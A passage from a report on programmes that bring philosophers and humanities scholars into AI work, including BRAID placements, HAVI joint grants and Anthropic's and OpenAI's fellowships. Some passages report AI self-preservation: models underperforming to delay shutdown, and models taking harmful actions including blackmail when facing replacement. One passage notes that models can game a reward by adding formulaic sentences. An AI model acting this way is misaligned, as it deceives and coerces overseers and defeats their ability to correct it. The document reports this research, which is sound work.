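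The most practical work is a workshop for a 2026 conference on human-computer interaction. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to bring together people from universities, companies and nonprofits to discuss how to expand red-teaming without losing human expertise or harming the people who do it. Besides agreeing on principles, participants would look for tools that an engineer could use directly, such as libraries of test scenarios and ways of calibrating automated tests. Taylor was among the organisers, but it isn't clear that the workshop came out of the fellowship, since Taylor had worked on technology and society for over twenty years and might have helped to organise it anyway.

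### Oonagh Murphy at Arts Council England

The record of Oonagh Murphy's placement is much clearer. Murphy, a lecturer in digital culture at Goldsmiths, University of London, spent 18 months from May 2024 at Arts Council England, which distributes public money to the arts. When Murphy arrived, the organisation had no position on whether its roughly 700 staff could use AI at work.

Murphy and the Arts Council's technology team began by surveying the staff, and 254 people replied. Murphy reports in *Responsible AI in Practice* that 42% of respondents were already using AI tools in their work, but only 20% had received any training. Artists and arts organisations had been asking staff about AI, but only 2% of respondents felt very confident about answering.

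The team then drafted guidance and showed it to a group of employees that Murphy chaired. The group deliberately included vocal critics of AI, some of whom had been reluctant to join. It made 47 comments and suggestions. A committee of directors insisted on turning the guidance into a binding policy because of the legal risks, and the staff union got the section on the environment moved to the front. The executive board adopted the policy in February 2025.

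Staff felt strongly that people should assess grant applications without help from generative AI. The Arts Council therefore announced that it did not use such tools to assess applications or make decisions about them, though applicants could use them for drafting. UKRI's *Building a responsible AI framework for the cultural sector* describes this as confirmation that AI "will not influence decisions" on £600 million of grants a year. That goes further than the statement, which covered current practice and allowed for a change of position. One of the Arts Council's five pilot projects tested whether AI could flag ineligible applications for human reviewers, but staff did not use the results in real decisions.

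The placement clearly produced something the Arts Council used. UKRI also credits it with a new permanent job there, and names six other organisations, including the National Gallery and the British Council, that are beginning to engage with or apply its approach. It is less certain how much of this would have happened without Murphy. The Arts Council's board approved its programme of AI work in the month the fellowship began, so the organisation would probably have written some kind of policy anyway. Murphy's influence is easier to see in how it wrote the policy, especially in the effort to involve staff who disliked AI.

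Murphy had a much easier route from research to action than Taylor did. Murphy's host wanted a policy, the people affected worked there, and its board could adopt the result. A finding about badly paid testers at an overseas supplier could need action from a company's buyers, its lawyers and the supplier, perhaps none of whom asked for the research.

### Evidence from fellows and hosts

No independent evaluation or final report on the BRAID fellowships as a whole appears to be public. UKRI's page on the programme, updated in October 2026, gives a total of 25 fellowships to date but lists no assessment of them. The programme has more than two years left to run, so an evaluation or final report may still be published.

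Until then, most of the evidence comes from fellows, their hosts and the funder, who all have reasons to present the placements favourably. Murphy wrote the Arts Council report jointly with the team that hosted the fellowship, and the Arts Council published it. The report mentions that the communications team helped manage how the work was presented, to reduce risk. It includes some awkward facts, such as the staff's lack of confidence, but readers can't know whether it leaves out others. Similarly, the Public Media Alliance (2025) hosted Kate Wright's £167,000 fellowship on AI in international public media and published the 34-page report from it.

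Anna-Maria Sichani's fellowship shows that a placement can also change hosts. Sichani began in November 2024 at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, planning to develop training for people who work in museums, archives and other heritage organisations. In April 2025 the project moved to The National Archives. Sichani doesn't explain why, but was able to continue with the same subject. Training for archivists is useful to many organisations, whereas a scholar studying how one AI company tests its models might have to start again after such a move.

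### The Berggruen Institute's philosophers in the laboratory

Some years before BRAID, the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, tried putting scholars much closer to engineers. Its "Transformations of the Human" programme placed junior researchers, philosophers, anthropologists and artists inside AI laboratories, where they were supposed to work beside engineers every day. The Templeton World Charity Foundation gave the institute more than $225,000 for these fellowships. Hosts included MIT and a laboratory connected with New York University and Facebook.

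The philosopher Jacob Browning joined the group of Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University. Browning's job was to notice philosophical questions that the engineers might miss and offer "cautionary observations". For example, if engineers said that their system "understands" a picture because it labels the objects correctly, a philosopher could ask what else understanding requires and whether the team's tests would show if it were missing.

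The institute wanted to learn how AI was changing ideas about what it means to be human, including ideas about creativity and caring. Preventing harm was not the main purpose. The fellows had no set problem to solve, which left them free to notice things nobody had thought to ask about but made success difficult to define. The grant announcement describes the fellows' planned work but not what they achieved.

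For AI safety, the most promising part of the design is the daily contact. A philosopher who hears engineers plan an experiment can question its assumptions before they run it. Taylor's subject required working away from the engineers, because red-teamers may work for a supplier thousands of miles from the people who build the model. Where a scholar needs to work depends on the problem, and a placement in a famous laboratory helps little if the relevant decisions are made elsewhere.

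### What placements offer, and what can go wrong

A scholar on placement may be able to attend meetings, read internal documents and see which rules employees ignore, while a mentored fellow usually learns about AI companies from published papers and people willing to talk. Such access would be especially useful for safety research, because companies can describe careful procedures in public and still skip steps before a launch. Placements also last longer than the three months that PIBBSS and GovAI offer, and an academic can take one without giving up a permanent job.

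BRAID placements are less suitable for a scholar who needs an introduction to AI safety. PIBBSS gives its fellows a reading group and, in most cases, a mentor who wants them to succeed as researchers, while a BRAID host mainly wants help with its own problem. A lawyer who already knows what to study may do well with a host, but one who is still learning how models work would probably learn more from a mentor.

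Scholars can depend on the host even before the research begins, because an organisation that sets the challenge can ask for help with staff training or customer trust and never ask whether it should release a product at all. Hosts do sometimes raise uncomfortable subjects, such as the problems with red-teaming included in BRAID's first call. It also helps that scholars can propose their own projects, but they still need a host to agree, and those most likely to find serious faults may have the most trouble getting in.

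Confidentiality would be a greater problem in safety research than in most of BRAID's projects. The Arts Council could publish its staff policy without endangering anyone. An AI company has a legitimate reason to keep successful attacks on its models secret until it has fixed the weakness, and sometimes afterwards. But it could give the same reason for hiding evidence of careless testing, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference. Scholars would be in a stronger position if they and the company agreed in writing before starting what the company could withhold, for how long, and who would settle a dispute. A university salary protects scholars' income if they fall out with the host, but it doesn't give them the right to publish.

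Even research that a company allows scholars to publish may never reach its engineers. A sociologist may write for other sociologists, in language that puts off everyone else, and a research department may have little influence over the teams that build products. Murphy met regularly with staff and directors, which gave people a chance to object to the draft and led to a document the board could adopt. A safety placement would need something similar, such as a named engineer who has agreed to respond to the findings and has the authority to change a test.

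## Joint grants led by a technical researcher and a humanities scholar

Unlike in a placement, the scholar in a joint project shares the lead with a technical researcher who can act on the findings. Neither supervises the other, whereas at PIBBSS a mentor supervises the fellow.

The risk with a joint grant is that the two leaders collaborate only on the application. A computer scientist can name a philosopher as co-leader and then barely involve them in the research, or a historian can treat a programmer as hired help. Funders have tried to prevent this by requiring leaders from more than one field, asking for research questions that matter to both, and attaching conditions to the funding.

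### Schmidt Sciences' paired research questions

Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2024, runs a grant programme called the Humanities and AI Virtual Institute (HAVI). In December 2025 it awarded $11 million for up to 23 teams, or nearly $480,000 each on average (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). The programme is meant to give humanities scholars AI tools for their own research and to use their knowledge to improve AI, which the funder thinks handles rare languages and historical and cultural differences poorly.

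Schmidt Sciences' *2026 Humanities and Artificial Intelligence Virtual Institute (HAVI) RFP*, which sets the rules for the next round, describes "ideal" projects as having leaders from both the humanities and AI. It does not require this, but reviewers check whether the team has strong leadership from each side. Applicants must also enter a humanities research question and an AI research question in separate boxes, then explain why AI is the right tool for the first and how the humanities will help to answer the second. Reviewers assess the project's likely effect on each field separately.

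The requirement to say in the second box what AI researchers would learn from the project is probably the most useful rule. A team that only wants software to transcribe old letters will struggle to answer. Applicants can always invent a question, so how well the rule works depends a lot on the reviewers.

The financial conditions do less to make people collaborate, because no rule fixes how the two fields divide the money. A team could spend nearly all of it on engineers. Schmidt Sciences limits indirect costs, such as university administration, to 10% of the budget, which leaves more for research. Teams can also ask for free computing time, which helps a history department without specialised chips.

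Schmidt Sciences offers awards at two levels. Level I, for new research, pays $100,000 to $299,999 over one or two years. Level II pays $300,000 to $800,000 over one to three years, and applicants must show results from an earlier stage. Two people who have never worked together can try a small project first and apply for a larger award if it goes well.

The 2026 HAVI round attracted more than 500 submissions from 42 countries, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Sarah Lang’s AXIS Project Receives 2026 HAVI Funding*. Schmidt Sciences chose 19 of them, fewer than 4%, to share $10 million over three years.

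### Who does what on a funded team

The historian Peter Bol leads a team studying how ideas spread through old texts across Europe and Asia. Harvard's *Research team awarded Schmidt Sciences grant for AI humanities project* puts the award at $600,000 and describes five case studies, on documents ranging from commentaries on Aristotle to midwives' registers. The languages include Armenian, Sanskrit and Tibetan.

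Computer scientists on the team will train small and medium-sized language models on these languages. They will also build a search system that follows links between texts to show where one author borrowed from another or how a concept changed in translation. Finally, they will release an evaluation method that combines numerical scores with expert judgement. The humanities scholars are hard to replace in that last step, because only someone who reads Tibetan can tell whether two similar passages flagged by a program reflect a borrowing or just a common phrase.

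Other teams divide the work differently. Princeton University's *Two professors receive grants from Schmidt Sciences to use AI* describes a $500,000 project on how legal ideas arise and spread. The computer scientist Peter Henderson leads it, and Deborah Pearlstein, who directs a programme in law and public policy, co-leads it. Tom Lippincott of Johns Hopkins University leads another project, which aims to build tools for finding patterns in literature and music. Within it, the English professor Meredith Martin runs a study of 336,180 poems. A separate study protects a scholar's independence, but it also makes it easier for the two halves of a project to become disconnected.

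Some of the pairs already knew each other well. Katherine Elkins, a literature professor at Kenyon College, and Jon Chun, who is affiliated with its scientific computing programme, set up an AI curriculum there in 2016. Knox Pages, a local news site, reports that they will receive up to $330,000 over 18 months to help small archives in New Orleans save decaying newspapers, recordings and sheet music.

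None of the 23 projects HAVI announced in 2025 is AI safety research. They apply AI to subjects such as medieval manuscripts, film and buried archaeological sites, and the 2026 rules exclude research on the ethics, policy and governance of AI. HAVI is useful here only as a model of how to pair technical researchers with humanities scholars.

Schmidt Sciences' smaller grants come a little closer to AI safety. Its *2026 Humanities and AI Virtual Institute Development Awards* (2026) lists 11 short projects, including "If Small Data Could Talk". In it, Idris Brewster of the organisation Kinfolk, Maria Antoniak of the University of Colorado Boulder and Frank Leon Roberts of Amherst will use James Baldwin's writings to study how language models represent, distort or erase moral and social values. Alignment researchers also need to know which values a model has picked up from its training data.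 But a model could describe Baldwin's values perfectly and still act on different ones, and safety researchers worry most about how models act.

Antoniak is also on a second of the 11 teams, which is using ideas from Jorge Luis Borges to map AI-generated fiction. Nathan Wasserman, who works on ancient Akkadian texts, and Patricia Murrieta-Flores, who works on colonial archives, are also on two teams each. This overlap may mean that people who can work comfortably in both fields are scarce, as mentors are in AI safety, but it could simply reflect who knew whom.

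### BRAID's demonstrators and the British-American call

The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), which funds BRAID's placements, has set much stricter rules for joint work. BRAID's demonstrators are three-year projects that test a responsible AI tool or practice in a real setting, such as a museum or a bank. UKRI's *BRAID Responsible AI Demonstrators* excludes single-discipline teams and requires at least three leaders. Applicants must also explain how the disciplines will work together and what the arts and humanities will contribute.

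The council and its American counterpart, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), also set up a joint call for research on AI's ethical, legal and social effects. UKRI's *AHRC BRAID DOT* gives the conditions for the first deadline, in March 2025.

| | HAVI, 2026 | BRAID demonstrators | British-American call, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Ideally from both the humanities and AI | At least three, with complementary expertise | One in each country |
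| Main subject | A humanities question and an AI question | Responsible AI in a particular setting | AI's effects on society, studied with humanities methods |
| New AI methods | Welcome if they serve the humanities | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Partners outside universities | Not required | At least two | Not required |
| Largest award | $800,000 | 80% of costs of up to £1.1 million | 80% of costs of up to £150,000 in Britain; $150,000 for an American team |
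| Longest duration | Three years | Three years | Two years |

BRAID's rules require a mix of disciplines but not a technical researcher. Most of the core team must come from the arts and humanities, which the council takes to include law, philosophy and design, so a team drawn only from those three fields could apparently lead a demonstrator project.

In practice, technical researchers took part. UKRI's *Responsible AI projects to boost creative and environment sectors* announced £3.5 million for three demonstrator projects, on live music, the making and archiving of artworks, and AI's environmental effects. Goldsmiths' *Computing researchers partners on responsible AI demonstrator projects* names two members of its computing department, Marco Gillies and Dan McQuillan, as partners on two of the three. The music project is building tools to help performers find audiences and get paid when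 AI systems use their work, which almost certainly requires programmers.

The British-American call protects humanities scholars more bluntly, by banning the development of new AI tools and algorithms. This keeps a joint project from becoming an engineering project in which the humanities scholar has only a minor role. But the ban probably also discourages many of the machine learning researchers these projects need, because they would have to give up the work that usually leads to publications.

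This call does more than the others to stop one partner from taking all the money. NEH's *Partnership Opportunity Notification* explains that a successful proposal goes through one review but receives two awards, one from each country's funder. The British and American budgets can differ, but the councils expect the two sides to do roughly equal work. But the rule balances countries rather than disciplines, so both leaders could be historians.

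In December 2025, the AHRC funded seven projects worth a total of £1.2 million. In one of them, according to the University of Glasgow's *UofG leads new international project tackling AI bias in speech recognition* (2025), Jennifer Smith and Faith Chiu of Glasgow are working with Nicole Holliday and David Bamman of Berkeley. They will compare how well speech recognition software handles Scots and African American English, and look for ways to reduce its bias. The funding rules allow them to measure the bias and recommend changes, but not to build a better system themselves. Bamman also leads a HAVI project on film and television, which is allowed to build new tools.

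### Joint work on AI safety itself

The clearest example of a philosopher and machine learning researchers working together on safety is the series of shutdown experiments by Elliott Thornley and his colleagues. Thornley's philosophy shaped both the training and the tests. Engineers who had taken only his reward formula could easily have stopped and reported success once their models chose early and late shutdown about equally often. Because of his theory, the team also tested whether the models would do a worse job to delay their shutdown, a harder test that the models mostly failed.

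This project would probably have been ineligible for all three grants in the table. It develops a new training method, which the British-American call forbids. HAVI excludes AI methods without a humanities focus, and BRAID's demonstrators need partners outside universities and a real-world setting for testing. A funder that wanted more work of this kind could borrow HAVI's paired questions but would have to change the subject matter. For the shutdown project, the two questions might be "What should an agent prefer if it is to accept being switched off?" and "Can training produce those preferences?"

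Schmidt Sciences funds research on safer AI through other programmes. One of them, AI2050, offered more than $18 million to 28 researchers in November 2025. Their subjects include safer and more trustworthy models, as well as AI for biology and medicine (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). The fellowships are for individual researchers, and the announcement includes no requirement for a partner from another field.

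American public money has funded some smaller pairings on topics close to AI safety. The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, a group of four universities led by the University of Maryland, gave just over $515,000 to five new projects in August 2026. *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026) describes one team made up of David Broniatowski, an engineering professor at George Washington University and the institute's deputy director, and Valerie Reyna, a psychologist at Cornell. They will use reports of real AI failures to study why people react differently to the same event. They also want to know whether explanations that fit people's values restore trust better than technical detail does.

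The project clearly needs a psychologist, but its connection to safety is uncertain. Restoring trust is good if the developer has fixed the fault, but a persuasive explanation could do harm if the system is still dangerous.

### Whether distance or discipline does the damage

HAVI's first large group of projects is a year old and the BRAID demonstrators run until early 2028, so it is too early to judge either by its results. The best evidence on whether such teams work comes from older research on scientists. Cummings and Kiesler's *Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations* examines 62 projects that the US National Science Foundation supported in 1998 and 1999. It compares projects by the number of disciplines and universities among their leaders, looking at how well each team coordinated its work and how many good outcomes it reported.

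Projects with more disciplines coordinated about as well as the others and reported as many positive outcomes. Projects coordinated significantly less well and reported fewer positive outcomes when their leaders came from more universities. Bringing the researchers together in person helped only somewhat.

*Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams* (Cummings, 2010) cites a larger study by the same pair, of about 500 projects, and collects other researchers' explanations for why distance hurts collaboration. People who work far apart have fewer casual conversations, know less about what their colleagues are doing, face more delays and misunderstandings, and are more distracted by events in their own departments.

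These findings are encouraging for a philosopher and an engineer on the same campus, but they may not fully apply. The National Science Foundation mostly funds science and engineering, and a physicist and a chemist count as two disciplines even though they share far more training than a philosopher and a programmer do. All the projects had won funding, so the study excluded pairs who failed to agree on a proposal. The researchers also reported their own outcomes, and they did so before video calls became routine.

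Cummings was also starting to look at differences between institutions, such as which journals are considered best, who gets listed as first author and when people teach. A philosopher and a machine learning researcher can disagree about all of these even if they work in the same building, and the disagreements can affect their careers as well as the project.

Even so, distance deserves more attention than funders have given it. The British-American call requires leaders on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Bol's team is spread over six universities in four countries, whereas the leaders of another HAVI project, the historian Abigail Firey and the computer scientist Muhammad Abu Bakar Siddique, are both at the University of Kentucky. They are building a chatbot for studying early papal writings (University of Kentucky, 2025). In its 2026 rules, HAVI tells each team to budget for two members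 to travel to a meeting of project leaders on the American east coast. The meeting may help teams learn from each other, but most of Bol's colleagues would not attend.

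## Anthropic's fellowship and company posts for philosophers

Applicants for a joint grant have to find their own technical collaborators, while an AI company already employs technical researchers. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, invited scholars in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law to work with its research teams for four months through its Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship, which runs from 12 January to 8 May 2027. No cohort has started, so there are no results, and most of what outsiders know about the fellowship comes from the company's job advertisement.

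Anthropic's advertisement, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, lists pay of $100,000 to $167,000 for the four months, or roughly $25,000 to $42,000 a month. The Center for AI Safety paid its 2026 fellows about $9,000 a month, so charities may struggle to compete for the same people. Each Anthropic fellow gets a defined project, a mentor at the company, and access to Claude and the company's internal tools for evaluating it.

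Applicants must have a doctorate, be finishing one, or have equivalent research experience. They must already have the right to work full-time in the United States, because Anthropic will not sponsor visas for fellows. The default location is San Francisco, and the dates cover most of the American spring term.

Anthropic does not ask for programming skills, but applicants must already use Claude and Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in their daily work. A philosopher who can't program could presumably describe a test in plain English and have Claude Code build it. But the requirement excludes scholars who avoid such tools on principle, and some of them might be unusually good at spotting Claude's faults.

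Twelve days before the deadline, Crawford (2026) reposted the call on a blog for law professors, under the headline *Conceptual Research Fellowships at Anthropic*. The headline mistakenly changed "Reasoning" to "Research", and the fellows' main task is a little different from research as most law professors know it.

### From a hard case to a test

Fellows will use their expertise to build evaluations, which test how well Claude reasons in their field, and reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks that a model attempts repeatedly during training, with a reward for good answers. In one of Anthropic's sample projects, an economist writes problems with known answers. The philosopher's project, which is harder to score, is to write difficult cases in ethics or formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief) that require judgement about what someone ought to do or think.

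Some philosophers already do a simpler version of this job. Samuel Elgin described consulting for AI firms in a comment on *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026), a list compiled by the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Elgin gives a model a dilemma, usually a moral one, asks what people ought to do and why, presses it on the weak points of its argument, and then writes a statement for the firm on what went well and badly. Elgin said the programming was "completely beyond me". Anthropic wants tests it can run again, but a written statement covers only one conversation, and somebody would have to repeat the work for the next model.

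Suppose a fellow starts with a case from medical ethics. A man learns he has an incurable inherited brain disease and makes his doctor promise to tell nobody. His adult daughter, who is trying to have a child, has a 50% chance of having inherited it. Should the doctor tell her?

Thoughtful people disagree about this, so the fellow can't simply mark "yes" or "no" as correct. A scoring guide could reward the reasoning instead:

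| What the answer does | Points |
|---|---|
| Considers why the daughter might want to know, and why she might not | 2 |
| Explains why the promise matters even if breaking it would help her | 2 |
| Looks for other options, such as persuading the father to tell her | 2 |
| Makes a recommendation and says which consideration decided it | 2 |
| Names a new fact that would change the recommendation | 2 |

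Even this short guide contains a questionable judgement. An answer that covers every consideration but refuses to choose could score six out of ten, while a decisive answer that ignores the daughter's wishes and the other options might get only four to six. The fellow has to decide whether the evasive answer is really at least as good, and could require a recommendation for any score above five. Two other philosophers could then mark the same 20 answers without seeing each other's scores. If their totals often differed by four points, the guide would be too vague to train a model with.

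The fellow could also test the model with variants of the case, even though the dilemma has no agreed solution. In one, a new treatment works if patients start it before symptoms appear, which makes the argument for telling the daughter much stronger. In another, the father drives a bus instead of managing a bank, which should make no difference. Suppose the model recommends telling her in 20 of 50 answers to the original case. If that number rises to 45 with the treatment and stays near 20 with the bus driver, the model is probably responding to the right facts. If changing the father's job raises it to 35, the model is responding to a fact that shouldn't matter.

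To turn the test into a training task, Anthropic's engineers could have a second model apply the guide and use the score as the reward. The method is most likely to go wrong here, because a model rewarded for naming a fact that would change its mind may learn to add such a sentence to every answer without reasoning any better. The fellow would therefore need to keep some cases out of training and read the answers to them closely, much as Elgin does now.

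### Safety research or a better product?

Anthropic reasons that many questions that will shape the future have no single checkable answer, and that AI could become a partner in thinking about them if it learns from the people who know the fields best. Anthropic includes AI safety among those fields.

That last point is the strongest safety argument for the fellowship. AI systems do a growing share of AI research, but safety work also depends on the hard-to-check judgements that Bowkis and colleagues described. A model that excels at problems with right answers but is poor at such judgements could produce a lot of convincing but mistaken safety research. Philosophers who found out where its reasoning fails would help make AI safer, even if they never wrote about AI risk.

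The opposing view is that the fellows will mostly be improving a product. Anthropic wants them to "evaluate, improve, and apply Claude's capabilities in their field", the same words it had used to advertise a fellowship for scientists and engineers. More than 20 scientists and engineers took part in a pilot earlier in 2026. According to Business Today, Anthropic says their datasets and evaluation methods now inform Claude's training and the company's internal science tests. The philosophers' hard cases could easily be used in the same way. A Claude that reasons better about regulation is worth more to a law firm. Better reasoning could also help a badly behaved model argue for a false conclusion.

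None of the five sample projects is directly about preventing harm from AI. The closest is a legal scholar's project to build datasets of law relevant to AI policy. Anthropic also does not list papers or other public results among the fellows' duties, so outsiders may never see the tests.

On this evidence, the fellows work mainly on capabilities, though their work could plausibly be useful for safety. They could make it more relevant to safety through the cases they choose. A philosopher might ask Claude to assess an argument that AI companies should stop building more powerful models, and then an equally strong argument about a different industry. If Claude found more faults in the argument against its own maker, the result would matter for safety, and Anthropic would have a commercial reason not to advertise it.

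Anthropic runs a separate fellowship for safety research. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, over 65% have published work from it, and over 35% of past fellows joined the company full-time. In one project, fellows put 16 models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers took harmful actions, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Fellows don't need a doctorate or experience in machine learning. But the projects are experiments, and Anthropic mentions backgrounds in physics, mathematics, computer science, cybersecurity and "other quantitative backgrounds".

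Even Anthropic's fellowship track for economics and policy required technical skill. USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering school, advertised that track to students alongside four others due to start in January 2027, and listed strong Python programming as the programme's main technical requirement. Many economists could meet that requirement, but few lawyers and hardly any ethicists could. The Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship has therefore probably opened Anthropic to scholars whom its other programmes would have turned away.

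### OpenAI's fellowship

OpenAI's first Safety Fellowship started in September 2026 and ends on 5 February 2027, so it has no results yet either. OpenAI (2026) listed ethics among the programme's priorities, with safety evaluation, robustness and privacy. It welcomed social scientists and said it valued research ability, technical judgement and execution over particular credentials. It was also "especially interested" in empirically grounded, technically strong work.

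An experimental psychologist who studies how people supervise AI agents would fit that description well. A moral philosopher could apply under "ethics" but would compete on technical judgement with people who build models, and OpenAI did not mention philosophy or law among the backgrounds it wanted.

OpenAI's fellows get a stipend, computing support and mentors, and can work beside other safety researchers in Berkeley, but they can't use the company's internal systems. They are expected to produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. Anthropic's conceptual fellows will see more of how the company tests its models but may have less to show anyone outside it. OpenAI's fellowship could therefore be more useful to a scholar who needs publications to get an academic job, despite the more limited access.

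### Philosophers on the staff

Fellows leave after a few months, while permanent staff can influence successive models. The best-known philosopher on the permanent staff is Amanda Askell, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2021. In 2019, she and Geoffrey Irving had proposed recruiting social scientists. Daily Nous' *Philosophers and Anthropic's Claude* (2025) reported a philosophy professor's description of her as head of "character training", the part of Claude's training that shapes how it behaves towards people and what it appears to value.

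Joe Carlsmith joined her in November 2025, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described the new job as helping to design Claude's character and its constitution, the document where the company sets out how Claude should act. Carlsmith had already written long reports on whether AI systems might seek power or scheme against their developers. In July 2026 Harvey Lederman, a philosopher on leave from the University of Texas, announced that he was moving to Anthropic to work on "alignment and character" while continuing to teach at New York University.

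At Google DeepMind, Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher who used to teach at Oxford, leads the work on AI and morality. According to the Observer, the company recently hired Henry Shevlin of Cambridge to work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence. Like the Future Impact Group's sentience projects, the work on consciousness is only partly safety research. Concern for AI systems can also conflict with safety. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told the Observer that granting them rights too early could make them harder to control.

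Daily Nous also names Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, and Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas at Google DeepMind. Counting Shevlin, that makes five philosophers at Anthropic and six at DeepMind. The total of eleven is about the number that the Center for AI Safety brought together for its 2023 fellowship. The list depends on what the editor and readers happened to know, and readers added others in the comments, including Geoff Keeling, who works on AI welfare at Google. The true number is certainly higher, but probably not by hundreds. Fortune (2026) reports that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, spoke of "several" philosophers at the company.

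In The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appears to claim that the company employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it wrote ChatGPT's rules. Moneywise reports that OpenAI consulted them, which could mean only that it sent each of them a questionnaire. Benjamin Sutherland, who wrote about the trend for The Economist, said in KALW's *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* that he could not get good numbers. Robert Long, a philosopher who runs a nonprofit on AI welfare, told the Observer that company posts alone were unlikely to change the job market much.

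### The charge of ethics-washing

Critics suspect that companies hire philosophers largely for appearance. This is usually called ethics-washing, by analogy with greenwashing, and means advertising a commitment to ethics that a company doesn't have or doesn't act on. The Week summarises a version of the charge from Wired, that having philosophers on staff suggests both that a company's models are advanced enough to need serious thinkers and that the company cares about safety. Even philosophers who are free to work as they choose ultimately answer to investors.

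Some critics go much further. In an April 2026 talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary accused some philosophers of helping the AI industry justify itself. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) treats philosophers in AI as the latest in a long line of "sell-outs" who have used their skill in argument to defend the powerful. Because this second charge applies to most of the history of philosophy, it is little help in deciding whether a particular job at a particular company is a sham.

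In *Los filósofos escriben el “alma” de la IA*, published by the Argentine news site El Destape, the Chilean philosopher Camilo Pino says that companies hire most of these philosophers for ethics-washing, and that their goals are technical, such as getting chatbots to recognise what they don't know. These two complaints are in tension, because a philosopher who makes a chatbot admit ignorance more often isn't there only for show. The job may still be narrow, since someone hired to improve a chatbot's answers has little reason to ask whether the company should release it.

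Akyol (2026), in *Thinkers Into Hinkers?*, focuses on that narrowness and worries that institutions turn thinkers into people who apply an accepted framework and no longer ask whether it is legitimate. This could happen even if the company is honest. A conceptual fellow at Anthropic will have a defined project and four months to complete it. Questioning whether Claude should give moral advice at all would be good philosophy, but it would make it harder to finish on time.

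The main reply is that the philosophers have real work to do. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, told the Observer that the companies were choosing people who "probe the issues" and not just "PR types". He knows the field well, but he also once taught Shevlin. Sutherland offered less personal evidence, telling his interviewer that philosophers hold fairly senior posts and write the documents that shape the models, including companies' constitutions and Google's AI Principles. A company that only wanted famous names could have put them on an advisory board instead of giving them this work.

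It is less certain how much these documents matter. *How political blinders hinder thought* praises the style of a leaked Anthropic document on Claude's character, which gives the model reasons where other companies rely more on fixed rules. It also quotes a researcher at OpenAI, whose own document mostly tells the model what to do. The researcher was "not sure" that the difference in style ultimately mattered much. Sutherland thinks users can see the effect in Claude's constant talk of honesty. But there are many ways to train a model to be honest, so this doesn't show what the philosophers' text contributed.

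Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade argue in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* that an ethics office is not merely symbolic if it has power within the organisation. This is a better test than reputation or motive. By that standard, philosophers who write the instructions that a company uses to train its main product have considerable power, but it is power over how the model behaves. There is no comparable public evidence that they can delay a release or turn down a customer.

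The site El Destape found it telling that none of the industry's philosophers joined the public debate when Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on military use of Claude and came into conflict with the Pentagon. Their silence could mean that they had no influence, but it could equally mean that they had argued for the refusal inside the company and saw no need to repeat the argument in public. Outsiders can't tell which, and that is itself a problem. Carlsmith showed the post about joining Anthropic to the company's communications staff before publishing it, while stressing that the views were personal. That is a normal courtesy to a new employer, but it leaves readers wondering what else by company philosophers the same staff have reviewed.

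Defenders also point out that universities have biases of their own. According to *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, journals are far more likely to publish an article that criticises AI than one that praises it, and philosophers win grants largely by finding ethical problems that need more research. Many academics also resent a technology that has filled their classes with machine-written essays. These are fair reasons not to treat professors as neutral judges. But a professor with a permanent post who comes to like AI keeps the salary, while a company philosopher who concludes that the company should stop may have to leave. Edward Harcourt, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, warns in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026) that attacking AI can also become a way for people to avoid their own responsibility for the values these systems absorb.

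The worry about rushed work applies even to philosophers with real influence. The Week cites The Atlantic's Lila Shroff, who wrote that the careful thought of philosophy is at odds with the pace of AI, and that some experts fear a "rush of low-quality work". Permanent staff are partly protected because they can bring years of earlier thinking with them, as Carlsmith did. Anthropic's conceptual fellows will have less protection, since the company wants people who are comfortable in a fast-paced setting and can deliver concrete results within a few months. A fellow might discover in March that careful philosophers can't agree on what a good answer to the doctor's dilemma looks like. That would be an important finding about training AI on moral questions, but the fellow might have no working test to hand over in May.

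## Recruiting scholars: who applies, who is chosen and what keeps others away

AI safety programmes have become very hard to get into. PIBBSS accepted 17% of applicants in 2022, and GovAI and ERA appear to have accepted fewer than 1% more recently. Some prestigious academic awards accept a larger share. The Guggenheim Foundation, which supports established scholars and artists, chose 223 fellows from nearly 5,000 applicants (about 4.5%), according to Daily Nous' *Three Philosophers Among New Guggenheim Fellows* (2026). The Gulbenkian Foundation's *Many applications, many countries, many fields* (2025) reports 459 applications for ten research fellowships in Portugal (about 2%).

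| Programme | Applications | Places | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS, summer 2022 | 121 | 20 | 17% |
| GovAI, 2025 | 18,000 | About 80 seasonal fellows | About 0.4%, if everyone applied for these places |
| ERA governance track, 2026 | Not given | Not given | 0.5%, according to one fellow |
| HAVI joint grants, 2026 | More than 500 | 19 teams | Under 4% |
| Guggenheim, 2026 | Nearly 5,000 | 223 | About 4.5% |
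| Gulbenkian, 2026–27 | 459 | 10 | About 2% |

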